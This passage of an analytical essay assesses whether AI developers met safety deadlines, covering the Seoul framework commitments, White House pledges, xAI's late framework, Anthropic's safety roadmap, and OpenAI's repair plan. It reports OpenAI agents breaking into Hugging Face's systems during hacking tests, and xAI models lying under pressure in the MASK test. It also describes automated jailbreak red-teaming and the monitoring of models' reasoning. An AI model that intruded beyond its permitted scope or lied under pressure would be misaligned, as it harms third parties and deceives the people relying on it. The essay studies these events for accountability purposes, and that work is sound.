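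Strict closure rules can keep obsolete recommendations open for years. In March 2007 the CSB recommended that BP appoint another non-executive director with experience of refineries and process safety. It closed the recommendation in May 2016, three years after BP had sold the Texas City refinery. By then BP had added several directors with relevant backgrounds and was using an independent expert to advise a board committee. The CSB accepted these steps as an alternative and published its reasons, although it based the decision on measures that BP had submitted.

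The recommendation still had a purpose, because BP owned other refineries. But some old recommendations are pointless, and a register full of them makes the urgent ones harder to find. Addressees may also stop trying to clear a list that never gets shorter.

An organisation can close an obsolete recommendation without claiming to have carried it out. It can record that the hazard no longer exists or that a newer recommendation covers it, as long as someone outside the organisation agrees. The NTSB and the FDA already have separate labels for such cases. Completion rates should exclude these closures, since otherwise an organisation could improve its figures by arguing that its hardest tasks were out of date.

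The Texas City agreements also dealt sensibly with hazards that might come back. As long as the unit that exploded stayed shut, BP didn't have to repair it, but BP had to send OSHA a repair plan at least 90 days before restarting it. In 2010 BP received a similar exemption for any other idle equipment. If the deadline for the required work on that equipment had passed, BP had to finish all of the work before restarting it.

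## Did AI developers meet the deadlines they accepted?

AI developers have rarely accepted a deadline with consequences like those in BP's settlement. In May 2024, however, 16 of them promised the British and South Korean governments to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February. Nine had published a finished framework by about that date. A tenth, Elon Musk's xAI, had only a draft, and the other six still had no framework at the end of 2025.

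### What the companies promised in Seoul

Most frontier AI safety frameworks specify in advance which model capabilities require the developer to add protections. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI may not release such a model until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September.

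The companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose those thresholds, and describe how they would keep risks below them. In the extreme case, they committed "not to develop or deploy" a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They also agreed to tell the public how they were carrying out these commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, according to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

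The only deadline was for publishing the framework, which was due by the summit in France that opened on 10 February 2025. The other promises had no end date, and a company could change its approach if it publicly explained why. The commitments were voluntary and did not make anyone responsible for deciding whether a framework was good enough.

### Who published a framework

Three days before the deadline, the British government revealed that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had also signed, as MLex (2025) reported. The table sorts all 20 signatories using METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list METR updates as companies publish their policies. The first row comes from a version made soon after the summit, and the last two come from the December 2025 version.

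| Framework | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Published by about the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | 10 |
| Added by METR by the end of March 2025 | Nvidia | 1 |
| Draft in February 2025, full version in August | xAI | 1 |
| Related document that METR does not count | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| None by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 6 |

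IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. Sources disagree about whether Zhipu AI, a Chinese company now called Z.ai, published a framework. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) records one as published and partly in use, but METR listed it as missing a month later. The institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, relied partly on companies' survey answers, so Z.ai may have described a document that outsiders could not find or that METR would not have counted.

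METR's report covered three frameworks in August 2024, 12 in March 2025, counting xAI's draft, and still 12 in December. This rise before the deadline looks a little like the drug approvals that bunched in the last month before the FDA's deadlines. The lack of change after March also suggests that companies that missed the deadline felt little pressure afterwards. METR's page named the missing companies for most of a year, much as the Chief Coroner names organisations that don't reply, but none of those still missing in March had satisfied METR by December.

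Some of these developers may have had little to write about, because the commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Others may have published frameworks since then, especially as laws in California and New York now require them from frontier developers.

### What the frameworks left out

A company could meet the deadline with a framework that omitted much of what it had promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts how many of the 12 contain each of several elements, and METR repeated the exercise in December. Its elements don't match the Seoul text exactly, but they are close. (A model's weights are the numbers that make it work, so anyone who steals them has the model.)

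| Element | Frameworks, March 2025 | Frameworks, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Tests designed not to understate a model's abilities | 7 | 7 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows its policy | 10 | 12 |

Only six developers had thresholds and conditions for halting both release and development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. That is half of those that published and 30% of those that signed.

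METR checked only whether each policy contained a given element, and some of the wording gave companies a lot of discretion. Meta limited certain security measures in its framework to what was "commercially practicable", and Google warned in its own that its adoption of some protections might depend on other developers doing the same. The Seoul commitments did not make one company's promise conditional on another's, though Google had a reasonable point, because one careful company can't protect the public from a careless competitor.

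Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors technology companies, graded the original 16 signatories on whether they had publicly fulfilled every component of the promise and on the quality of their policies. Ten, including Meta, had not fulfilled every component, according to the press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short on Safety Promises* (2025). Six received an F, the same as the number of original signatories without even a draft. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and the group found every company's risk thresholds vague.

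A campaign group has a reason to grade strictly, and a letter grade for quality is partly subjective. The finding about missing frameworks is more reliable, because METR, which offers to help companies write frameworks, found much the same thing.

OpenAI met the deadline with a framework it had published in December 2023, five months before it made the promise. In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, prepared for the Paris summit, OpenAI said it planned to publish a revised version "later this year". It met that vague deadline by publishing the revision before METR's December count.

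### xAI's missed date

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) was dated 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened. It applied only to future models "not currently in development", and most of its limits were the placeholder "X%", followed by an example. The company said it planned to release an updated version "within three months".

That made the new version due on 10 May. However, xAI repeated the sentence unchanged in a second draft dated 20 February, so the deadline could be read as 20 May. xAI published no new framework by either date. The Midas Project, counting from the first draft, publicised the missed deadline (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). In July, xAI released its Grok 4 model without any safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

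The full version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), is dated 20 August. It was 102 days late by the first draft's deadline and 92 days late by the second's. Gallagher calls it six months late in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's own tracker. Her figure is also fair, because she counts from the Seoul deadline, which a draft framework full of placeholders hardly met.

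The delay did not produce a stricter document in every respect.

| Subject | Draft, February 2025 | Full version, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biological and cyber knowledge | Six tests, each with an example limit | Most of the same tests, no limits |
| Answering restricted biology and chemistry questions | No limit | Fewer than 1 in 20 |
| Lying under pressure | Example limit of 50% | Fewer than 1 in 2 |
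| Seeking power or resisting correction | Four measures, each with an example limit | No limits |
| Learning of an imminent disaster | "Would immediately notify" the authorities | "May notify" them if warranted |

The example limits in the draft were strict. For a test of practical virology, xAI suggested a limit of 15%, when the best models already scored 35%. It never promised to adopt those numbers, and the new limit of 1 in 20 may be more useful because it applies to the answers the model gives people, regardless of its underlying knowledge. But xAI set no date for the further limits it said it planned to add.

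The limit on lying comes from MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The limit is loose, because a model can lie in almost half the cases and still pass. Even so, according to Gallagher, about a week after publishing the limit, xAI released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a coding model. The sentence that sets the limit contains no such exception, and Gallagher argues that losing control is a greater danger with models that carry out tasks on their own. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

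xAI has since replaced the document twice. It dated xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) 30 December, two days before California's law on frontier AI took effect, and declared that it complied with that law. The latest version is xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective from 30 June. It is only one example, but the company that missed its own date by three months had a document ready for a legal one.

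### The undated promises to the White House

American companies had made an earlier set of promises with almost no dates. Seven signed the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights, label AI-generated pictures and sound, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The White House said the companies had chosen to start "immediately". It is hard to hold them to that because it sets no date after which they have clearly failed.

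In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They gave each of the 16 companies a point for an indicator only if the company's own documents, made public by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator required. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

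The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with four. The worst result was for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored nothing. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes work out at 17%.)

The overall average is slightly inflated. Fourteen companies received full marks on the four indicators for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound, many because they made no models that produce either. Without those indicators, the average falls to about 47%. Every company also earned a point for belonging to a government consortium, whether or not it had shared anything useful there.

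Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while those that signed in September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues doubt that two extra months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. They think the commitments suited the first group's businesses better. If so, a good score may reflect what a company was already doing more than any effort to keep its promise.

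### What outsiders can and cannot see

Public evidence can show whether a framework exists, what date the company put on it and what it contains. It can also show that a company broke its own numerical limit, if the company publishes the score, as xAI did.

Public evidence is much weaker for work done inside a company. A zero for weight security means that the researchers found no suitable document, but the company might have excellent security measures that it prefers not to describe. Most of the White House commitments didn't require disclosure. Some secrecy is clearly avoidable, though, because at least one company had published evidence for each of the three security indicators.

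The scores can also be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, earned its point on protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

Asking the companies doesn't solve the problem. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute described the frameworks of Anthropic and xAI as published and "substantially implemented", based on the companies' survey answers. It described OpenAI's as only "in progress". Less than three months earlier, xAI had exceeded its own limit on lying by its models. In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, reviewers gave xAI a D+ for its safety framework and gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each.

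Outsiders also struggle to judge whether a developer kept a promise when the promise is open to interpretation. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cyber capability. The Midas Project thought this classification should have triggered safeguards against a model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

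The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini model for difficult problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new risk evaluations after any "material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the older evaluations still applied, then that the company had done additional ones. Both companies may have acted in good faith, but each was interpreting a rule it had written itself.

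### Later grades and weaker promises

By the summer of 2026, some companies had withdrawn part of what they published for the Seoul deadline. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". All four were among the six companies that had conditions for halting both release and development.

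This resembles re-baselining, except that the companies changed the task rather than the date. Counting published frameworks wouldn't reveal the change, because each of the four companies still had one. Anthropic argued that it couldn't keep such a promise alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The argument is serious, but Anthropic already had competitors when it signed in Seoul.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports how seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral, which had also missed the Seoul deadline, came last. It told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights openly and let customers add their own controls.

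These grades measure safety policy in general, so they are only indirect evidence of whether companies kept their promises. The institute has long wanted stronger action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern. Four companies, including xAI and Mistral, did not answer its survey, which may have lowered their grades. The finding about pause commitments depends less on anyone's standards, since readers can compare their old and new versions.

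### Did the date help?

In the simplest comparison, companies did only slightly better on the Seoul commitments, which had a deadline, than on the White House commitments, which had none. Ten of the 20 Seoul signatories, or 50%, published a safety framework by about the deadline, and 12 had published one in full by August 2025. The companies that signed the White House commitments scored 53% on average. But the two groups contain different companies, so one group's results are weak evidence about the other.

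A better comparison uses the ten companies that signed both sets of commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Eight of them (80%) had published a framework by the end of March 2025, while the same ten averaged 63% on the White House indicators. This gap is weaker evidence for deadlines than it appears, because only five of the ten had frameworks with thresholds and conditions for halting both release and development.

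Even the better comparison is weak, because publishing a document is easier than securing model weights, and much easier for an outsider to confirm. At least two companies had written their frameworks before they promised to. The Paris summit also put executives in front of ministers and journalists, which might have hurried them even without a written deadline. The White House study covers 30 different tasks, some so vague that two careful researchers often disagreed about them.

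The deadline probably led several companies to produce frameworks sooner. By March 2025, nine more companies had at least a draft than METR had covered in August 2024, and so many are unlikely to have chosen the same few months by chance. There is little sign that the deadline made the frameworks stronger or helped companies keep to them.

This is roughly what to expect when a promise has only one deadline, set for its easiest part. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report what they have done about each part of a commitment six months after making it. A report from the Seoul signatories in August 2025 could have shown which thresholds were in use, who had tested the models and what remained unfinished. It would also have given the companies that missed the first deadline a second one. Anthropic has since published a series of later dates in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, though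 it chose those dates itself.

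## What does Anthropic's dated safety roadmap show so far?

By late November 2026, six goals on Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap had come due. Anthropic clearly met two of them on time and, on a generous reading, two more. It moved the date of the fifth and retired the sixth after its deadline with parts undelivered. It also finished a seventh goal almost three months early. This is a short record, and nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic.

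### How goals replaced the pause pledge

Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, until February 2026 the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of dangerous capability. The pledge always had an exception, at first only for an "extreme emergency". The second version of the policy extended the exception to cases where a competitor was about to pass the same level without equivalent safeguards.

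Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It keeps the existing protections against people seeking help to make chemical or biological weapons. Stronger safeguards, such as security that could stop a foreign state from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them.

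Neither promise applies if a close competitor has weak safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review in his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz considers this the most likely situation. Anthropic no longer promises to pause in that case, though it clarified in April on its policy updates page that it may still choose to (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's main reason is that a pause by one company could leave less careful developers to set the pace. Its announcement of the new version (Anthropic, 2026) added that the old capability levels had proved hard to apply. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. A company has a reason not to declare that a model has reached a dangerous level if doing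 so might force it to stop work.

The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of "ambitious but achievable" goals. It calls them public goals and "not hard commitments". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, keeps that wording. Anthropic can miss every goal and still train and release new models. The goals resemble the voluntary commitments of American nuclear operators, except that Anthropic doesn't make them to a regulator.

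### Why publish a date that doesn't bind?

Anthropic hopes the roadmap will act as a "forcing function", something that makes people do work they would otherwise put off. Anthropic (2026) explains in the roadmap that many of the goals require people in different departments, who answer to different managers, to work together. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that this work can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. Suppose a security engineer needs two weeks of help from a product team that is about to launch. A published date strengthens her case, because a manager who refused would have to explain why the company should miss it.

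As evidence, Anthropic points to the protections against chemical and biological misuse that it activated in May 2025. It says the old policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. This is good evidence that a written policy can change what a company does. But the old policy required such safeguards before new models could launch, so a late safeguard could have delayed a product, while a late roadmap goal delays nothing. The 2025 example is therefore evidence for a stronger mechanism than the one Anthropic now uses.

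A defender could reply that staff worked hard on those protections because the company's leaders had publicly backed them, whether or not anyone expected a pause. If so, the roadmap should work nearly as well.

### The record, goal by goal

The table combines the roadmap's log of changes with Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), which archives the original wording of goals that the company has finished, changed or dropped. As of 24 November 2026, the latest entry in the log was from 19 October.

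| Goal | First date | Latest date | Outcome | Evidence Anthropic gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Same | Done 29 March | Says leadership received it |
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Same | Done "by April 2nd" | Names two projects |
| Study of a highly isolated research environment | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" | Describes prototypes and a list of controls |
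| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Same | Declared done 8 July | Points to its Advanced AI Framework |
| Prototype that traces outputs to a specific model | 30 September 2026 | Same | Done 30 September | Describes the prototype and a fault it caught |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Same | Retired 19 October | Describes what it did and didn't do |
| Automated red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Same | Done 6 October 2026 | Results of 24 comparisons |
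| Proposal on embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Same | Open | – |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Same | Open | – |
| "Eyes on everything" monitoring | 1 January 2027 | Same | Open | – |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Same | Open | – |
| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Same | Open | – |

The research environment and the tracing prototype are the two moonshot projects, so Anthropic first set dates for them on 2 April. It added the two open policy goals on 19 October. The other eight date from February.

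### A goal met on time with no date after it

Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention", so they can be confident that sensitive information is safe. If it did this for everyone, detecting misuse of its models would be much harder. In February it promised an internal report on how better retention rules could improve its safeguards, and finished it three days early.

According to the goal's summary, Anthropic would then set new roadmap goals based on the analysis, but the details allowed it to announce within six weeks that it wouldn't. It did so on 5 May. Anthropic said that it had begun a major project on retention for certain future models, and that other internal processes would provide enough pressure to finish it.

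That may well be true, but it gives outsiders no date to check. It is also in tension with the roadmap's rationale that internal processes often need help from a public deadline. Anthropic met both deadlines without having to change how long it keeps any customer's data.

### A goal with a test written in advance

The red-teaming goal has the best evidence. Red-teaming means attacking your own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Anthropic also runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to give answers its safeguards should block. In February it promised an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty's participants combined, and said it would judge success by whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than theirs.

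To check this, Anthropic tested its automated system on the eight questions it had given bounty participants between April and September. It ran each question against three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

Because Anthropic stated the test eight months before it announced the result, it had less room to choose a flattering measure afterwards. But the February goal covered classifiers for both chemical and biological weapons, and the published results mention only biological ones. Comparing the best answers shows which side found the strongest attack on each question, but not how many different attacks each side found, which matters to anyone who has to block them all. Anthropic plans to publish a fuller account but has not said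 when.

### The on-time rate, calculated twice

The on-time rate covers the six goals that have fallen due. It doesn't yet include the red-teaming goal, which is due in January. Including it now would inflate the rate, because goals finished early would count immediately while slower ones wouldn't count until their deadlines.

| How to treat the doubtful cases | Original dates | Revised dates |
|---|---|---|
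| As on time | 4 of 6 (67%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| As late or incomplete | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |

The data-retention report and the tracing prototype count as on time in every cell. The prototype checks that the model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would make it easier to catch an attacker who had secretly altered the model. Anthropic no longer calls the technique "provable", because it now thinks a broader range of methods would be enough, but it says the prototype does what the goal described.

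Three goals are doubtful:

- **Starting the moonshot projects.** The deadline was 1 April, and Anthropic says it had finished "by April 2nd". It was either on time or a day late, which makes no difference to anyone's safety.
- **The proposals for policymakers.** The deadline was 1 July. On 8 July Anthropic said it considered its Advanced AI Framework to fulfil the goal, but neither the log nor the archive says when it published the framework.
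- **The isolated research environment.** The study was four and a half months late by its original date. By the revised date it was on time if it was complete. Anthropic had promised a list of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. It reports a list of controls and prototypes for measuring lost productivity, but doesn't clearly say that it finished the analysis. It also did little on physical security, although that was arguably part of the wider project and not of this first phase.

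All of these rates count the constitution goal as missed. If Anthropic excluded it as retired, the most generous rate, which uses revised dates, would rise from five out of six to five out of five. Anthropic publishes no such rate, but retiring a missed goal could raise one by this much.

There are only six goals, so judging one differently changes the rate by 17 percentage points. The goals also differ greatly in difficulty. The two due in April required Anthropic to write a report and start some projects, and it had said it was "highly confident" of meeting both.

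### The security study that moved

On 5 May, ten days before the study was due, Anthropic moved the deadline for the research environment. It wanted to put the staff and money into its broad security improvements first, and expected this to make its systems safer than the original plan would.

Anthropic did this re-baselining fairly openly. It announced the change before the deadline, gave a reason and kept the old date in the archive. The reason is plausible, since fixing ordinary weaknesses in a company's systems may be more urgent than designing for extreme security. But Anthropic didn't bring forward the July 2027 date for the broad improvements, so readers can't see whether that work sped up.

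In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future". The study was late but seems to have been useful, and it was perhaps worth doing earlier.

### The constitution goal

Claude is Anthropic's family of AI models, and its constitution is a public document describing how Anthropic wants it to behave. The October goal was to check more thoroughly and systematically whether Claude's training and behaviour follow this document. On 19 October, 18 days after the deadline, Anthropic retired the goal and explained what had happened to each part.

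| Promised | Reported in October |
|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution up to date | Done |
| Assess Claude's behaviour against the constitution | Done for all assessed models |
| Use interpretability, which examines a model's internal workings | Done, and in all recent safety reports on new models |
| Thoroughly test its safety arguments, probably with deliberately misaligned models | Done, but less extensively than planned |
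| Check a representative sample of training data | Done at first, then no longer routinely |

Anthropic stopped the routine data checks because they found nothing that its existing reviews hadn't already caught. Before retiring the goal, it repeated the check on another sample, and again the check flagged nothing. That is a reasonable basis for dropping a check, but this one covered only inconsistencies that Claude itself could detect. The data may be fine, or it may have problems that the check couldn't detect.

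In February, Anthropic had expressed high confidence in the parts of the assessment work that didn't involve interpretability, and only moderate confidence in the interpretability work. It delivered the interpretability work but did less testing of its safety arguments than it had planned, and it gave no reason for the shortfall.

Anthropic has promised to strive not to weaken goals "because we simply can't execute". It is hard to say whether it kept that promise here. Dropping a redundant check reflects a change of mind about what works, but doing less testing than planned looks more like a failure to finish. The label "retired" covers both, so a status such as "partly met" would be more informative.

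One dated promise remains from this goal, and Anthropic changed it in July. It originally said it would update the public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. The 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the new text, internally or externally. Suppose Anthropic revises the text on 1 March and deploys the first model trained on it on 1 July. The public version would be due by 30 May under the old wording and by 29 September under the new wording. A good argument for the new rule is that the public text should describe the models people are using. But Anthropic described the change as clarifying the language, even though it can delay publication by months.

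### How good is the reporting?

The roadmap preserves its history better than most of the public registers in other industries. A reader can find the old wording, the old date and usually the reason for a change without searching for deleted pages. Anthropic also volunteered unflattering details, such as the reduced testing, that an outsider could not easily have discovered.

The records contain some errors. An earlier copy of the roadmap from Anthropic (2026) gave 15 September as the new date for the research environment, instead of 30 September. Anthropic corrected this on 29 July and logged the correction, but the archived May version shows the corrected date in place of the original one. In the roadmap, Anthropic also still expects to be "consistently implementing" its measures for upholding the constitution by early 2027, although it has retired that goal.

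The larger weakness is that Anthropic judges and retires its own goals. The archived goals name neither an owner nor an outside verifier, both of which a good progress report needs. The policy requires an outside review about once a year, but that review covers only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic maintains a roadmap without checking whether any of the work was good.

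Anthropic also redacts parts of the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers. That is reasonable for security work, but it makes some goals hard to assess. All full-time staff, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, can read the full version. An employee who knows that a goal is unfinished could therefore object if Anthropic claimed it was complete. This is a useful check, but it depends on someone being willing to challenge their employer.

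Under the policy, Anthropic must also discuss in its Risk Reports any goals it has changed or missed. It publishes these reports every three to six months, and outsiders sometimes review them.

### The argument over non-binding goals

Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He found some good details in the roadmap, but he objects that Anthropic can change its plans at any time and decides for itself whether its safety arguments are strong enough, so everybody else has to trust it. He also worries that without a pledge to pause, Anthropic will lose the practical ability to do so. A pledge gives a company reason to prepare its contracts, staff and customers for a pause, and without one it may never make those preparations.

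Williams and Freund were initially negative about the change but became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and would rather it admitted this than left in place a promise it wouldn't honour. They think near-term goals make its progress easier to judge than the old policy's vague requirements for future models did. But they describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework", and suggest it could commit a minimum number of staff or amount of money to the roadmap. That seems a good idea, since a company controls its budget much more directly than its research results.

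Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks it preserves the original purposes of the policy, including pressure on the company to reduce risks. He argues that AI changes quickly, so a firm promise can tie a company to expensive work that later turns out to matter little. He also argues that targets work best when they are hard but possible, because staff who think a target is impossible may gamble on long shots, or carry on as before and hope the deadline never arrives. In his view, missing a public goal still embarrasses the company, and that may be enough to keep people working.

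The record so far partly supports each side. The red-teaming result suggests that a hard but possible goal can produce good work, though nobody can tell whether Anthropic would have built the same system without a public date. The data-retention goal supports the critics, because Anthropic stopped setting public dates just as the work moved from writing a report to changing its practices. Anthropic's decision to delay the research environment could support either side. Anthropic says it used its flexibility to do more valuable safety work, but a company that wanted to free staff for a product launch could have given the same explanation.

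The disagreement depends partly on whether the old pledge would ever have made Anthropic slow down at a dangerous moment. If it would have, even once, the twelve dated goals don't make up for losing it. If Anthropic would instead have used the exception as soon as a pause became expensive, it lost little by dropping the pledge and gained a more useful list. Nobody outside the company can know which is true, and perhaps nobody inside it can either.

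After the August edition, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the Risk Reports, because Anthropic had disclosed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. He was praising the reports, not the roadmap, but both depend on Anthropic's willingness to publish bad news about itself.

### Has anyone copied it?

There is no clear sign that another frontier developer has published a comparable roadmap. In March 2026 Williams and Freund hoped that other companies would adopt one, and in October Anthropic still expressed the same hope in its roadmap. Other developers have announced individual dates, such as xAI's deadline for a revised framework, which it missed. But a single date is much less useful than a list that is kept up to date and published with its old versions.

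Williams and Freund also feared that other companies might use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return. Some have since weakened their pause commitments, though they weren't necessarily copying Anthropic.

### The dates still to come

The five open goals will test the roadmap harder than the first six did, though some would be difficult to fail. By 15 January, Anthropic will either publish a proposal for a policy framework on the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to. This is closer to a response deadline than a completion date, because explaining a refusal would meet it. The proposal on embedded evaluators, due on 15 December, has no such alternative.

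Anthropic has an ambitious monitoring goal. It wants central records of all its critical AI development work, and wants AI to search them for signs of theft, sabotage or other worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. But the goal's title commits it only to "moving toward" that state by 1 January. The goal for attack investigations, due the same day, is clearer. Anthropic wants a system that can investigate misuse with little or no human help, starting with possible cyber attacks on some of its products.

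Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of its list of broad security improvements, which could mean 60% of the items or 90%. Unless it says which items it finished, readers won't know whether the hardest ones are unfinished. On 19 October it added two areas to the list, the physical security of data centres and the security of the computing platforms its models run on. It probably needed to add them because it is building more of its own data centres.

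The security improvements may also come too late, even if Anthropic finishes them on time. Anthropic thinks AI systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then. The security improvements aren't due until 1 July, several months later.

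## Who can hold an AI developer to a date for repairs?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Six weeks later OpenAI published a plan to prevent a repeat, but gave no completion date for any part of it. No American regulator clearly had the power to set one. The European Commission gained that power over some AI models in August, but the power may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

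### OpenAI's plan of action

OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then asked the company to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million in computing power for cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In a statement on 24 July, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no timeline, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On its web page about the incident, OpenAI (2026) promised the report "in the coming weeks". It published the report on 26 August, 36 days after the disclosure, which is faster than most accident investigations.

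In that report, OpenAI lists 34 numbered measures in four groups. The table sorts them by the wording OpenAI used, so a measure it "is developing" counts as under way. (Alignment means getting models to behave as their developers intend.)

| Part of the plan | Measures | In force | Partly in force | Under way or planned | With a completion date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of research systems | 14 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
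| Monitoring of models' reasoning and actions | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alignment training and testing | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Incident response | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

OpenAI listed 21 of these measures under "Changes made", but it described only five of them as fully in force. One of the "changes made" was a tool, still in development, for halting tests across the company. OpenAI listed that tool in two parts of the plan, so the total of 34 is slightly too high.

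Some of the measures, such as training models to be more honest, are open-ended research and couldn't sensibly have a completion date. But building the shutdown tool is an engineering job, and OpenAI could have estimated when it would work.

The plan does include time limits for responding to alerts. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. Staff who receive the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Anyone with access to the logs could check whether staff do this. These limits are more useful than a completion date in one respect, because they apply to every serious alert for as long as the system runs.

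OpenAI's own internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board reviewed the plan. Like BP's monitor after the Texas City explosion, they are no substitute for an outside inspector.

### When could training restart?

OpenAI also stopped some of its work while it made repairs. It restarted when it judged that its own conditions had been met.

| Work stopped | Stated condition for restarting | Restarted | Announced |
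|---|---|---|---|
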